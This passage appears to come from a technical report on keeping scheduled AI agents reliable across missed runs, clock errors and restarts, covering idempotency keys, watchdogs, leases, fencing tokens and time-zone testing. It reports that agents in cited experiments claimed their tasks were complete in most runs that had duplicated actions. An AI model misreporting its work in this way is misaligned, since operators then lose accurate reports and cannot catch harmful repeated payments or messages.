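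Li then changed the simulated services so that every action accepted an idempotency key. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate for the four models in this part of the study.

| Fault | Few actions accept a key | Every action accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| Request succeeded, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Request succeeded, service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request took effect late | 61% | 9% |
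| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key with the first request or a different key with the second. None of the 432 late requests that an agent repeated with the original key caused a duplicate.

Li's agents could remember a key because they retried within one run. A second scheduled run usually has no memory of the first, so its model would invent a new key. The harness should therefore create the key and save the exact request before sending it, so that a retry sends the saved text instead of asking the model to write it again. The harness should also limit a run to the actions its job allows, because if a refund and a voucher have separate keys, a customer could receive both. A single key for the customer's complaint would cover both actions.

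Agents were poor at reporting duplicates. In 90% of the runs that had one, the agent reported that the task was complete. An operator who wants to count duplicates has to check the mail, billing or payment system.

Preventing a repeat does not establish whether the work is done. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested agent actions with lost or delayed replies. Three simpler designs each repeated 66 of 100 actions. A design with keys and a log repeated none, but it left the outcome unknown in all 100 trials. Adding a step that compared the log with the target system after a crash settled all 100. That comparison needs a reliable source, because finding no result may mean that the action failed, is still pending, or has finished without showing up yet (*RetryBench*, 2026).

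### Three jobs, six hours late and started twice

Suppose an agent's machine loses power on Monday 7 December, from 07:50 to 14:00. Three jobs are due at 08:00. One pays a supplier's €4,000 invoice, which is due that day. Another summarises overnight customer messages for a 09:00 meeting. The third reads the temperature of a clinic's vaccine refrigerator and alerts staff if it is too warm. At 14:00 the scheduler starts all three late, and at 14:01 a standby copy of the scheduler starts them again.

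| | Payment | Daily summary | Safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours late | Pay once, if the invoice is unpaid and the approval is valid | Write one summary and mark it late | Check at once and report the gap |
| Started again | Send nothing new | Skip | Check again |
| First result unknown | Look it up, then ask a person | Write it again | Check again |
| Time uncertain | Hold the payment and ask | Write it and flag the date | Check at once |

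Skipping the payment could cost a late fee, and paying twice would cost €4,000 until the supplier returns it. So the agent should pay late but at most once, using a key that identifies the invoice. The run that starts at 14:01 sends the same key, so the bank returns the first result instead of paying again. If the bank doesn't accept keys and the first result is unclear, only a person or the bank's records can settle whether the payment went through.

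The summary has lost much of its value because the meeting is over, but staff may still want it that afternoon. Sending one late copy is a reasonable default, and a second would only be clutter. If the machine had come back at 23:00, the agent could have skipped it and covered the messages in the next morning's summary.

A repeated temperature reading does almost no harm, and a missing one could mean spoiled vaccines, so the check should run at least once. Running it six times would not recover the missed readings. A normal temperature at 14:00 doesn't show that the refrigerator stayed cold all morning. The agent should therefore report the six-hour gap and read the refrigerator's own log if it has one.

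### A procedure for waking up

The harness can run the same procedure at startup, after sleep and before each scheduled job. In the pseudocode below, `now` has an earliest and a latest possible value, because the clock may be slightly wrong.

```
now = earliest and latest possible time, from comparing clocks
if the gap between them is too wide:
    check an independent time source and narrow it if possible

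if the time-zone rules have changed:
    recalculate stored start times

for each job:
    due = start times since the last one handled, up to now.earliest
    if due is longer than the job's limit:
        ask, and go to the next job
    for each run that the job's missed-run policy selects from due:
        key = the name of this piece of work
        if key is marked "done":
            skip
        else if key is marked "started":
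            if that run is still active: leave it alone
            else if its result is visible: mark key "done"
            else if the service still accepts the key:
                resend the saved request, then mark key "done"
            else: ask
        else if now.latest is past the run's deadline:
            skip and report
        else if the work is no longer wanted:
            skip and report
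        else if the permission may have expired:
            ask
        else if this process can claim key:
            mark it "started", save the request, act, mark it "done"
    record the due runs as handled
```

Only one process can claim a key, so if both schedulers reach that line at the same time, one goes ahead and the other stops. The claims must be in storage that both schedulers can read, because if each machine kept its own file, both could pay.

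The procedure finds one overdue run for the 14:00 payment. The invoice is unpaid, the deadline is midnight and the approval lasts until 17:00, so the agent claims the key and pays. At 14:01 the standby copy finds the key marked "started" or "done" and sends no new payment.

Ordinary code can do all of this except, in some cases, decide whether the work is still wanted. A rule can check whether an invoice has been paid, but the model may have to judge whether an apology to a customer still makes sense after six hours. The model should decide before the harness claims the key, and the harness should record the reason for any skip so that a person can reverse it.

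### Time as an interval

When a program asks Spanner, Google's worldwide database, for the time, the program gets an earliest and a latest value, with the true time between them. In the design Google described in 2012, each machine checked its clock against time servers every 30 seconds and allowed for drift of 200 microseconds per second in between. The possible error therefore grew by up to 6 milliseconds between checks, on top of about 1 millisecond for the check itself.

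Spanner uses the interval to give changes to the data timestamps that match the order in which they happened. Suppose a machine's clock reads 10:00:00.000 and may be wrong by 4 milliseconds either way. Spanner gives the change the latest possible time, 10:00:00.004, as its timestamp. It then waits about 8 milliseconds, until the earliest possible time is past that timestamp, before it reports the change as complete. The true time has by then passed 10:00:00.004, so any change that starts after the report gets a later timestamp, whichever machine handles it.

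An agent can allow for clock error by waiting before it does something that must not happen early. If an announcement is due at 09:00 and the agent's clock may be up to two minutes off, the agent should send it when the clock reads 09:02. Waiting does not help with an expiry, because the permission may run out in the meantime. If an approval ends at 15:00, the agent should treat it as valid only until its clock reads 14:58.

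The method depends on a realistic estimate of the clock's error. Google gets one from its own time servers, which use GPS receivers and atomic clocks. An ordinary harness could compare several independent servers and add a margin, but if a trusted server set the clock to the wrong year, the estimated error would still be small. Outdated time-zone rules add a separate uncertainty of an hour to any limit written as a local time, such as "until 15:00 in Havana".

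### Permissions, and the cost of refusing

An agent's permission to act can expire after the agent has checked it. If an approval ends at 15:00, for example, the agent might send a payment at 14:57 that the bank processes at 15:02. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* distinguishes services that check permission when they accept a request from those that check when it takes effect. Only the service can stop a late payment at the moment of processing, so the agent's owner needs to know when the service checks.

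Approvals without an end date are another risk for late runs. In Claude Desktop, a user can choose "always allow" for a tool, and that approval applies to later runs of the task until the user revokes it. A catch-up run at 23:00 therefore has the same permissions as one at 09:00, when someone was there to notice a mistake. A run that lacks an approval waits for an answer. An agent that asks at 09:04 and gets a "yes" at 18:00 may continue with the morning's information, so the harness should repeat the checks above after any long wait.

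When the time is uncertain, a better default than stopping every job is to let agents keep reading, checking and sending alerts, and to hold actions that are hard to undo. An agent that stops every job until someone confirms the date would stop the refrigerator check too. If a company's time server fails, all of its agents may stop at once and send their owners hundreds of questions.

Waiting is sometimes the right first step. *FinalityBench* (2026) includes 45 pairs of payment cases that look identical when the agent has to decide, although one payment will later go through and the other will fail. Waiting may be the best first move in both. Li tested waiting as a general rule. When a request could take up to two hours, an agent that waited an hour before checking got 84% of tasks exactly right and took 50 minutes per task on average. With keys on every action, added automatically by the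 harness, the agent got 94% exactly right and took a minute and a half per task.

### Which defaults have evidence behind them

The argument for catching up on missed work is based on real losses, such as the Ubuntu machine's missed backups on the night clocks went forward. No published comparison shows that one catch-up run is better than several, or that Anthropic's seven-day limit is better than Temporal's one-year limit. These defaults reflect product designers' judgements about typical use. Google's preference for skipping missed runs comes from long experience of running cron, but Davidovič gives no count of incidents.

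The 2012 Azure incident supports a limit on catch-up work, because an automatic limit stopped the failing recovery from spreading. But a limit can also block a job, as one did for ten days in the Kubernetes log.

Agent users have had double runs, including the Cursor user whose automations ran at both 6 and 7 a.m., although the cause and harm are unclear. The evidence that keys prevent duplicate actions is much stronger, but it comes from experiments with simulated services. Treating permissions as uncertain near their expiry is engineering judgement. The interval method works in Spanner, a database with excellent clocks, but there seems to be no public case of an agent acting on an expired approval because its clock was wrong.

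## Watchdogs that still work when the clock is wrong

A harness can check for missed runs and duplicate actions only while it is running. If it freezes, something outside it has to detect the freeze. A watchdog is a separate timer or process that acts when the system it watches fails to report in time. It may reset the system, stop it or call a person.

### How a watchdog works

The simplest watchdog is a hardware timer, a small circuit that counts down from, say, two seconds. The program on the main processor regularly restarts the countdown. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit resets the processor.

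A crashed program may still send the signal because, as Ganssle explains in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, crashed code often jumps to the wrong place and keeps running, perhaps in a loop that includes the signal. A windowed watchdog also resets the processor if a signal arrives too early. In one mode, some Freescale chips accept the signal only in the last quarter of the period, so a two-second timer would need a signal between 1.5 and 2 seconds after the previous one. Ganssle also recommends giving the timer its own clock, because the processor's clock may fail, and preventing the program from changing the timer's settings.

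On Linux, systemd can do a similar job for each service. The manual for systemd services describes a setting, off by default, that kills a service that goes too long without sending a "keep-alive" message. Another setting restarts it. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Systemd Watchdog* uses this for the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each machine. The kubelet sends a message at half the time limit, so with a 30-second limit, a message can be almost 15 seconds late without systemd killing the kubelet.

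If systemd itself fails, a hardware watchdog can reset the machine. Operators should check that the watchdog is on. In *Detecting Systemd crash*, Poettering (2024) first wrote that systemd sets it up by default, then corrected the statement.

None of these can alert anyone if the machine loses power or its network connection, but an outside heartbeat check can. The job sends a message to a monitoring service hosted elsewhere after each run, and the service alerts someone if an expected message does not arrive.

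Clock changes can cause errors in this check too. Suppose a job runs at 09:00 New York time every day, and the monitor expects a message every 24 hours with 30 minutes' grace. On 1 November 2026 the run came 25 hours after the previous one, so the monitor would have raised a false alarm at 08:30, before the job was due. A monitor for a local-time job needs the job's time zone and the current rules for that zone.

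### Clementine

The American space probe Clementine mapped the Moon for two months in 1994 and then set out for the asteroid Geographos. On 7 May, according to NASA's *Clementine*, a computer problem made a thruster fire until it had used all the propellant. This left the probe spinning about 80 times a minute, and controllers had to cancel the flyby.

Ganssle writes that the processor had already handled about 3,000 arithmetic errors of the same kind, but this time its data turned to nonsense and then froze. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect on the hung processor. A hardware reset worked, but almost no fuel remained.

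The designers had foreseen a stuck thruster and put a time limit on firings. The clock was not at fault. The limit was software on the same processor, so it stopped working when the processor hung. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the project did not use, although the lead software designer objected.

Ganssle blames the loss on a few missing lines of watchdog code, but reports that the software team doubted whether a simple watchdog would have caught this failure. If the crashed program had kept sending the signal, a simple watchdog would not have gone off. A windowed one would have had a better chance of catching the failure. The thruster fired for about 11 minutes, plenty of time for either kind to act.

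The team already knew the processor could hang, because controllers had needed about 16 hardware resets before that day. The Space Studies Board's *Mission Implementation* adds that Clementine was launched before all its software had been written and tested because the schedule was tight. The board thought the operations team's exhaustion by the end of the lunar mapping might have contributed to the loss.

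### When the watchdog reads the same clock

A watchdog on a separate machine can still fail if it uses a wall clock to measure how long a program has been silent and someone changes that clock. ZooKeeper, a service for coordinating programs on many machines, had this fault for years.

Each program that uses ZooKeeper has a session, which it keeps alive with regular messages. If the messages stop for too long, ZooKeeper ends the session and releases whatever the program had claimed. Such a claim is a lease, which expires unless the holder renews it, so that a crashed holder cannot block everyone else forever.

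Reed explains in *Session timeout detection can go wrong if the leader system time changes* that ZooKeeper's leader, the copy in charge, calculated the wall-clock time when each session would end. Suppose several agents with 30-second sessions all renew them at 12:00:00, so the deadline is 12:00:30. At 12:00:10, a correction moves the leader's clock by an hour.

| Step | Clock after the step | What the leader does |
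|---|---|---|
| One hour forward | 13:00:10 | Ends every session at once, although every agent reported ten seconds ago |
| One hour back | 11:00:10 | Waits another hour and 20 seconds before it ends any session, even if an agent has crashed |

After the forward step, standby agents take over jobs that the original agents are still doing. After the backward step, no standby agent takes over the crashed agent's job for an hour.

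Dunning, in *Zookeeper should be tolerant of clock adjustments*, reported that a single command moving the clock forward an hour ended all sessions. Apache ZooKeeper's *time calculations should use a monotonic clock* reports strange session behaviour after a faulty time-server setup on a group of machines. Versions 3.5.1 and 3.6.0 fixed the problem by measuring elapsed time instead of wall-clock time. Apache ZooKeeper's *Zookeeper C client should be tolerant of clock adjustments* records a separate change to the C client, which also kept time with the wall clock.

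Reed suggested that a leader give up its role if its clock jumped far forward, so that a new leader would calculate fresh deadlines. This works even if the new leader has the wrong date, since a clock with a constant error measures durations correctly. But if a faulty time server moved the machines' clocks one after another, each new leader might have to step down.

When the system clock stepped backward, some timers in the data store Redis stopped, which also stopped it from copying data to other servers. *Force expire all timer events when system clock skew is detected* (Jokea, 2012) changed Redis to fire every timer at once after such a step. Housekeeping tasks can run early without harm, but an agent with the same repair would send every pending reminder and pay every pending bill immediately.

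### Leases and fencing tokens

Timing a lease with a monotonic clock keeps a clock step from ending it early, but the lease holder may still pause without detecting the pause. The documentation for Apache Curator, a ZooKeeper client library, describes a program that stops for longer than its session timeout. ZooKeeper gives its lock to another program, and when the first one resumes, both briefly act as if they hold the lock. An agent can pause like this whenever its laptop sleeps or its virtual machine stops.

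*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommended fencing tokens for this problem. A fencing token is a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lock, and the lock holder sends it with every change.

1. Agent A receives the lease with token 7 and prepares to change a customer's record.
2. A's virtual machine pauses for five minutes, and the 30-second lease runs out.
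3. Agent B receives the lease with token 8 and changes the record. The database saves 8 as the highest token it has received.
4. A resumes and sends its change with token 7. The database rejects it because 7 is less than 8.

The database compares two whole numbers and needs no clock, so it doesn't matter how long A was away or what date A's machine shows.

antirez (2016), the developer of Redis, disagreed about how useful this is. Kleppmann had criticised Redlock, a locking method that antirez designed. antirez replied that anyone whose storage can reject outdated changes hardly needs a strong lock, and that many locks protect things that cannot check a token, such as a physical object or another company's service. antirez also argued that a random token would do. The holder writes its token into the record first, and later changes the record only if that token is still there.

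A random token prevents both agents from changing the record based on the same reading of it, but random tokens have no order. If A paused before writing its token and its lease expired, A could wake up and replace B's token with its own, so that A's change would succeed and B's would fail.

The objection about outside services matters most for agents, because an ordinary mail service won't check fencing tokens. A harness can send all outgoing actions through a gateway, a single program that does check them. A small gap remains, because an action that has passed the gateway may take effect after the lease has moved to another agent. Idempotency keys help with this if the service accepts them.

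antirez did agree that Redis and Redlock should use monotonic time. Redlock does not need the machines to agree on the date, only to count seconds at roughly the same speed. antirez gives the example of clocks that count five seconds with an error of up to 10%, so that the real time is between 4.5 and 5.5 seconds. With that error, a 30-second lease might end after 27 real seconds. A holder with a slow clock should therefore stop when it has counted 24 seconds, which could be as many as 26.4 real ones. It should start counting before it requests the lease, because the reply may be slow to arrive.

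A program can't compare monotonic readings from two machines, or from before and after a reboot. Suppose a lock server that has been running for six days records that a 30-second lease ends at 518,430 seconds, and then reboots. Twenty seconds later its counter reads 20, and the lease appears to have six days left.

Linux creates a new random identifier at every boot. A program that saves this identifier with each clock reading can recognise and discard readings from an earlier boot. After a reboot, the lock server can wait slightly longer than the longest lease before it grants new ones, since every old lease must have ended by then. Redlock has an optional delay like this. The delay causes a short interruption but doesn't depend on the date.

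### Restarts that help and restarts that repeat the fault

A restart clears a fault caused by long uptime, like the Boeing 787's, but not one caused by the date, as Deep Impact's probably was, because the date is the same after the restart. Restarting Claude Desktop on 8 March would probably not have ended its loop either, since the tasks and the time zone would have been the same.

A watchdog cannot distinguish between the two kinds of fault, so it needs a limit on restarts. By default, systemd allows five starts within ten seconds, according to systemd-devel's *Excess of StartLimitBurst* (2019). This limit ends the restarts of a program that crashes immediately, because systemd waits only a tenth of a second before each one.

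The default limit of five starts in ten seconds does not stop the restarts when a program keeps hanging. If a 30-second watchdog kills the program each time, starts are about 30 seconds apart. The program would restart about 2,900 times a day, and an agent might pay for a model call each time.

An example on PID EINS!, Poettering's blog, limits a service to four starts in five minutes, after which systemd reboots the machine. A program that hung at every start would reach this limit in about two minutes. If the date caused the hang, the machine would keep rebooting every few minutes. The Kubernetes example removes the limit. That makes sense for the kubelet, because the cluster can't use the machine without it and restarting it does little harm.

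An agent should have a restart limit that, once reached, leaves it stopped and alerts someone. systemd can also lengthen the wait between restarts, for example from 10 seconds to 20, 40, 80 and then 160. This helps when the cause may pass, as the hour skipped at the start of daylight saving time does.

An agent that has reached its limit needs a safe resting state that holds even if the failed program keeps running. Ganssle describes a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. When its software crashed, the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the source, but the crashed code was still running and reopened the shutter while an executive's head was in the beam. The gateway can refuse an agent's payments and messages until a person lifts the block, while still letting the agent read data and alert its operator.

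Operators also need to know that restarts are happening. Ganssle describes a product whose watchdog was resetting it up to several thousand times a second, yet users complained only of slow responses.

### What a heartbeat does not show about an agent

A heartbeat proves that a process is running, but not that it is making progress or acting at the right hour. An agent in Vancouver with outdated time-zone rules would send a heartbeat every morning but do its 09:00 job at 10:00. An agent that had finished its work and was sleeping until the end of its allotted time would also look healthy.

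Ganssle proposes a better check for devices that run several tasks at once. Each task adds one to its own counter whenever it runs. A separate task regularly compares every counter with a minimum and a maximum, restarts the hardware timer only if all are within range, and then sets the counters to zero. A task that starts every 50 milliseconds should run about 20 times a second. For less predictable tasks, Ganssle suggests recording the counts over a day or a week of testing and using them to set the limits.

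The same method works for agents over a longer period. An agent that checks an inbox every 15 minutes should run 96 times in 24 hours, so an operator might set the limits at 94 and 98. The count should cover 24 elapsed hours rather than a local day, which has 92 runs when clocks go forward and 100 when they go back.

A watchdog should at least check for progress. The check is more useful if it counts results as well as runs, and gets those counts from outside the agent. For the inbox, the monitor could look up the age of the oldest unanswered message. It should not rely on the agent's own account, because the agents in Li's experiments usually reported success even after duplicating an action.

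The gateway enforces the maximum as a budget, such as 20 emails an hour. If a timer loop like OpenClaw's sent emails, the gateway would block them after the first 20 in that hour, whatever had caused the loop. A budget tied to the calendar date is weaker, because a clock that jumps to another day renews it early. The gateway should measure the period with its monotonic clock and, after a reboot, treat the current period's budget as used up.

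A budget does not catch a single action taken at the wrong time, so the monitor also needs an independent time source. Each heartbeat can include the agent's UTC time, time zone, offset and tz database release, so the monitor can compare them with its own.

When a heartbeat arrives, the watchdog saves its own monotonic clock reading as the time of the agent's last report. It then compares the UTC time, time-zone offset and time-zone data release in the heartbeat with its own. If the UTC times differ by more than two minutes, the watchdog holds the agent's outgoing actions and sends an alert. If the offset differs from the watchdog's current offset for that zone, it sends an alert that the time-zone rules are wrong. If the agent's time-zone data release is older than the watchdog's, it sends an alert that the rules need updating.

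every minute, for each agent:
    if time since its last report, on my monotonic clock, is over the limit:
        alert
    if its results or run counts are out of range:
        alert
```

For the Vancouver agent, the offsets would have matched until 1 November and differed afterwards. Comparing releases would have given a warning months earlier. The monitor should get the time from a different supplier than the agent does, because a faulty server like Telstra's could otherwise give both the same wrong date.

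The table shows which faults each check would catch.

| Fault | Heartbeat | Progress check | Action budget | Independent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harness | Catches it | Catches it later | No help | No help |
| Agent runs but finishes nothing | Misses it | Catches it | No help | No help |
| Timer loop repeats a job | May miss it | Catches it if runs have a maximum | Limits the damage | No help |
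| Job an hour late under old rules | Misses it | Probably misses it | No help | Catches it |
| Clock jumps 55 days | Misses it | May miss it | Limits the damage | Catches it |

### False alarms and missed failures

A shorter time limit detects failures sooner but is more likely to treat a slow, healthy system as failed. Kubernetes suggests a limit of about 15 seconds for the kubelet, does not support limits under one second, and advises against limits over ten minutes. Curator's default session limit is 60 seconds, and very low limits are risky, according to its documentation.

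Agents need at least two time limits, a short one for heartbeats and a longer one, perhaps an hour, for progress, because a model can reason for ten minutes before it does anything visible. If the harness sends a heartbeat only when the model finishes a step, a 30-second limit will kill a healthy agent. The harness's main loop should send the heartbeats itself and keep running while it waits for the model, because heartbeats sent independently by another part of the harness would continue after the main loop froze. systemd can also end any run that exceeds a fixed length, though this is off by default.

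False alarms can do as much damage as the fault itself. On LCROSS, a NASA Moon probe, the fault-management software treated an error as persistent and switched to another sensor for velocity measurements. The new readings were noisy but within specification (NASA, 2013). The control system tried to correct the noise, which fired the thrusters far too often and wasted propellant. Clementine, by contrast, lost its fuel because no automatic protection acted.

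The failures a watchdog looks for are rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent hangs once in 100 days, and an hourly check wrongly reports a hang once in 1,000 checks. The 2,400 checks in 100 days would produce about 2.4 false alarms for each real one. Waiting for two bad checks in a row would remove nearly all the false alarms if errors in successive checks were independent, but it would delay detection of a real hang by an hour.

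One sudden clock change can make every check fail at once. In Jenkins' *Slave disconnects after moving the windows clock forward*, a tester deliberately moved the clock forward, and Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software, lost its connection to a working machine in the middle of a build. If all of a monitor's agents go silent in the same second, a problem with the monitor's own clock or network connection is more likely than all of them crashing at once, so it should check those before it restarts anything.

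The response can also depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Holding an agent's payments for ten minutes does little harm, so one suspicious reading is enough to justify it. Killing an agent halfway through a task may leave a payment in an unknown state, so the monitor should first check again and get confirmation from a person if one is available. For the clinic's refrigerator check, staff should get an alert after the first missed reading, even if most of those alerts are false.

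## Testing software and agents across time boundaries

A watchdog limits the damage after an agent has started work. Operators could find many of the same faults earlier by testing, but the test has to run through a clock change, and ordinary tests almost never do.

### The odds of crossing a clock change

Suppose an operator tests an agent in New York for *D* days, starting on a random date. The test crosses a clock change if it starts within the *D* days before one. Clocks change twice a year, so the probability is about 2*D*/365.

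| Length of trial | Chance of crossing a clock change |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 16% |
| 90 days | 49% |
| 180 days | 84% |
| 238 days | 100% |

The formula holds only for trials shorter than the winter gap between changes, which is 126 or 133 days. A longer trial that starts in the winter gap always crosses a change, so the probability becomes the winter gap plus *D*, divided by 365. The summer gap is 238 days, so a trial must last about eight months to be certain of crossing a change. It must last about a year to be certain of including both a skipped hour and a repeated one.

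Most automated tests last minutes. A ten-minute test started at a random moment has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of running across one of the year's two daylight saving changes, and the real chance is lower because few developers are working at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. A test that does run across a change also needs a job scheduled in the affected hour. An agent whose only job is a 09:00 briefing will pass even if its scheduler mishandles jobs set for 02:30.

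Some tests pass or fail depending on the season. In *A Date with CPAN, Part 8* (2016), a Perl programmer describes tests that passed in February and failed after the clocks went forward, with no change to the code. Arkency's *The timezone bug that hid in plain sight for months* describes a related fault in a financial platform. The code converted historical dates to UTC using the offset in force on the day it ran. A January date was therefore converted correctly in winter but was an hour off in summer, so a test run in January with January data would miss the bug.

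### What studies of date and time bugs found

In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 151 date and time bugs from open-source Python projects, along with their fixes. Time-zone mistakes were the largest contributing factor. Most of the bugs involved building a date or time value incorrectly, often because the programmer had misunderstood a library's defaults or its behaviour in unusual cases. Most were also confined to a single function, and simple changes to a few lines fixed them.

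Small faults in single functions suit small tests that take little effort. But the study's sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. A fault that appears for one hour a year is less likely to be noticed, so the study probably undercounts the kind that matters most to an agent running unattended.

Developers can also search code for time errors without running it, so the date doesn't matter. Liva (2018) checked 939,861 methods (the functions of a Java program) in 20 open-source projects and found 146 time errors, with 12 false alarms. At about 7 milliseconds per method, the whole check would take under two hours. It can find only the patterns its rules describe, and the number of errors it missed is unknown. CodeQL's *Unchecked return value for time conversion function* is a similar check for one kind of leap-year bug in C and C++, and developers can run it on every change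 to their code.

There seems to be no later study on the scale of the Python one, and none that counts such bugs in agent harnesses.

### Ways to move the clock

The simplest method is to write functions that take the current time as an input instead of reading the clock. A test can then call `next_run(job, now, zone)` with 01:58 on 14 March 2027, when New York next skips an hour, and check that the function returns within a second and that the result is later than `now`. That test would catch an endless search like the one that froze Claude Desktop, and it can run on any day of the year. Sonar's *The java.time bugs that don't throw exceptions* argues that AI-written tests rarely pass in a clock, because few training examples do. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in making this claim, but anyone whose agent writes its own scheduling code can easily check whether the agent's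 tests pass one in.

Random inputs help find cases that nobody thought of. One Elasticsearch test, which picked time zones at random, passed for a few weeks and then began to fail on some machines. It had picked Antarctica/Macquarie, and only machines with the 2020b release of the tz database had rules that put clocks back there. The developers could then reproduce the bug with any change that puts clocks back. A test result therefore applies only to the tz database release it ran on, and operators should repeat the tests after each update.

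When code reads the clock directly, a tester can substitute a fake one. Python's time-machine library changes the language's built-in time functions while a test runs, according to *Introducing time-machine, a New Python Library for Mocking the Current Time* (2020). The change affects only one Python process, so a separate database or scheduler still uses the real date.

libfaketime reaches further. On Linux it places itself between a program and the system library that most programs ask for the time, so the program needs no changes. The Perl programmer used it to show that the tests still passed when the date was 1 February. It has gaps, however. The Debian manual warns that it does not work with programs that carry their own copy of the system library, and that others may bypass it. Programs written in Go normally read the clock without that library, so it would not fool Kubernetes' scheduler.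 It also has to intercept each kind of request separately. libfaketime's *Releases* shows that support for timerfd, which programs use to ask Linux for a wake-up, arrived only in version 0.9.10. Under an older version, a program could read a false date of March and then ask the real clock, still in December, to wake it in March.

Linux time namespaces give a group of processes its own CLOCK_MONOTONIC and CLOCK_BOOTTIME, but not its own wall clock. They can therefore be used to test for faults caused by long uptime, but not for faults caused by clock changes. Arch Linux's *time_namespaces(7)* explains that including the wall clock would have made the kernel more complex and slower. On a freshly started machine, a tester can give a container a monotonic clock that already reads 21,470,000 seconds. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, probably the kind in the Boeing 787's generators,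 would then overflow after 81 minutes instead of eight months.

Setting a whole machine's clock forward is the most thorough of the simple methods, because the kernel, the disk and every program get the new date. *Themis* (2026), a tool that looks for faults in file systems, sets a virtual machine's wall clock just past the 32-bit limit in January 2038, touches a file and reads back its date. It found that ext2, an older Linux file system, does have a 2038 defect. The Perl programmer tried this method first, but the virtual machine's clock kept resetting itself even after the time-setting service had stopped.

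A test should set the clock to a few minutes before a clock change and then let it run at normal speed. If a tester instead sets it from 18:00 on Saturday to 09:00 on Sunday, Debian's cron applies its three-hour rule and skips the jobs in between, so the test does not show how cron handles the overnight change.

Faults that involve several machines need more elaborate tools. Jepsen, Kyle Kingsbury's toolkit for testing databases, sends requests to a group of machines while it moves some of their clocks forwards, backwards or rapidly back and forth. It records every request and reply, then searches the record for results that a correct database could not have produced. The same approach would suit two agents that share a lease.

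FoundationDB, another database, goes further and simulates a cluster inside one process, including its disks, network and clocks. A single random number determines every event, so a developer can replay a failure exactly by reusing that number. Waiting takes almost no real time because the simulation jumps to the next event. TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, does much the same, with simulated clocks that can drift or jump.

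This simulation works because the developers designed all of the code to take time, storage and messages from the simulator. An agent cannot fully meet that condition, since its model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers can replace the model with recorded answers, but only until the agent does something the recording doesn't cover.

### What a faked clock cannot reach

An operator who sets a machine's clock forward from 5 December 2026 to 14 March 2027 puts it 99 days ahead of the real date. Every 90-day certificate, a common kind, now looks expired, so the agent may lose access to its model and its mail before the test begins. Switching off certificate checks gets the test running but hides a real effect of a wrong clock. It is better to send outside traffic through a small relay program that keeps the real date.

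Remote services also keep using the December date. They may reject requests with a March timestamp, and their replies will carry December dates. The model's provider can add its own date too, as OpenAI's web search tool did in the Bogotá case, so the model may receive two dates three months apart. Testers usually replace these services with imitations that follow the test clock. This makes the test repeatable, but an imitation calendar only does what its programmer expected the real one to do.

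An operator can test some behaviour of real services without a false clock. For example, to find out how a calendar service handles a skipped hour, the operator can book an event for 02:30 on 14 March 2027 on a test account and read it back. The same method shows how the service handles a monthly reminder that starts on 31 January.

### The year 2000 programme

Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies carried out by far the largest test of this kind. They first had to find every program and device that handled dates. Programmers then either widened two-digit years to four digits or used windowing, a cheaper repair in which, for example, 00 to 49 means 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 means 1950 to 1999. Windowing postpones the problem until the end of the window. Some programmers also ran old software with its dates set back 28 years, the period after which weekdays and leap years repeat.

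The US Congress's auditors expected testing to take 50% to 70% of a Year 2000 project's time and resources. Testers moved clocks forward on separate machines and added years to the dates in copies of real data. They tested more than one midnight in 2000, since 3 January was the first working Monday, 29 February existed only because century years divisible by 400 are leap years, and 31 December was the 366th day.

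In March and April 1999, more than 400 American securities firms traded imaginary shares with one another on four simulated days, from 29 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, to check that their systems worked together, which testing each system alone would not have shown. Testing could also cause failures. In February 1999, staff checking for year 2000 problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally locked up its monitoring computers for several hours.

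The US Commerce Department put American spending on the Year 2000 date problem at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, but some systems still failed. Card terminals in some British shops stopped working on 28 December 1999 because they looked four working days ahead. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites failed at the rollover, and the Pentagon blamed a patch meant to prevent such failures. At a Sheffield hospital, a computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and so their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women were wrongly told they were at low risk, and nobody found the error until May.

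People still disagree about whether the spending on Year 2000 repairs was necessary. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less and avoided disaster, as did many small American firms that waited to see what broke. Defenders reply that few faults appeared in January 2000 because testers had already found and repaired real ones. They add that the countries that started late depended less on computers and could install software that vendors had already repaired for other customers. Part of the spending bought new computers that companies would have needed anyway.

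The comparison between countries is good evidence that some systems didn't need such costly preparation, because staff could have repaired them after they failed. It is much weaker evidence about banks and hospitals, where a wrong result can spread or go unnoticed for months, as in Sheffield. An agent's operator also has to choose, on a smaller scale, between testing in advance and repairing after a failure. If a morning briefing arrives late, the operator can fix the problem afterwards, but jobs that make payments, delete data or send messages are worth testing in advance.

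### Agent benchmarks that move the clock

Several benchmarks for agents now use a simulated clock so that long scenarios don't take a month to run. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run coffee businesses for 90 simulated days, and each trading command takes 30 simulated minutes. They work only from 09:00 to 19:00, so they are never active in the hours when clocks usually change. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), thinking and waiting use up simulated time in an office day that ends whether or not the agents have finished. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can watch a web page until something happens. Its tasks last ten minutes by default, and a setting can make them longer.

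*SCLATE*, a system from Apple (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a real long-running agent. It uses libfaketime to run Claude Code, Codex and Hermes on a simulated calendar without changing their code. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps ahead when the agent is idle, so one run covered 40 days in 11 hours. The built-in schedulers of Claude Code and Hermes followed the simulated clock. MetaClaw, the benchmark used in that 40-day run, had originally put dates only in the prompts, so files and schedulers still had the real date.

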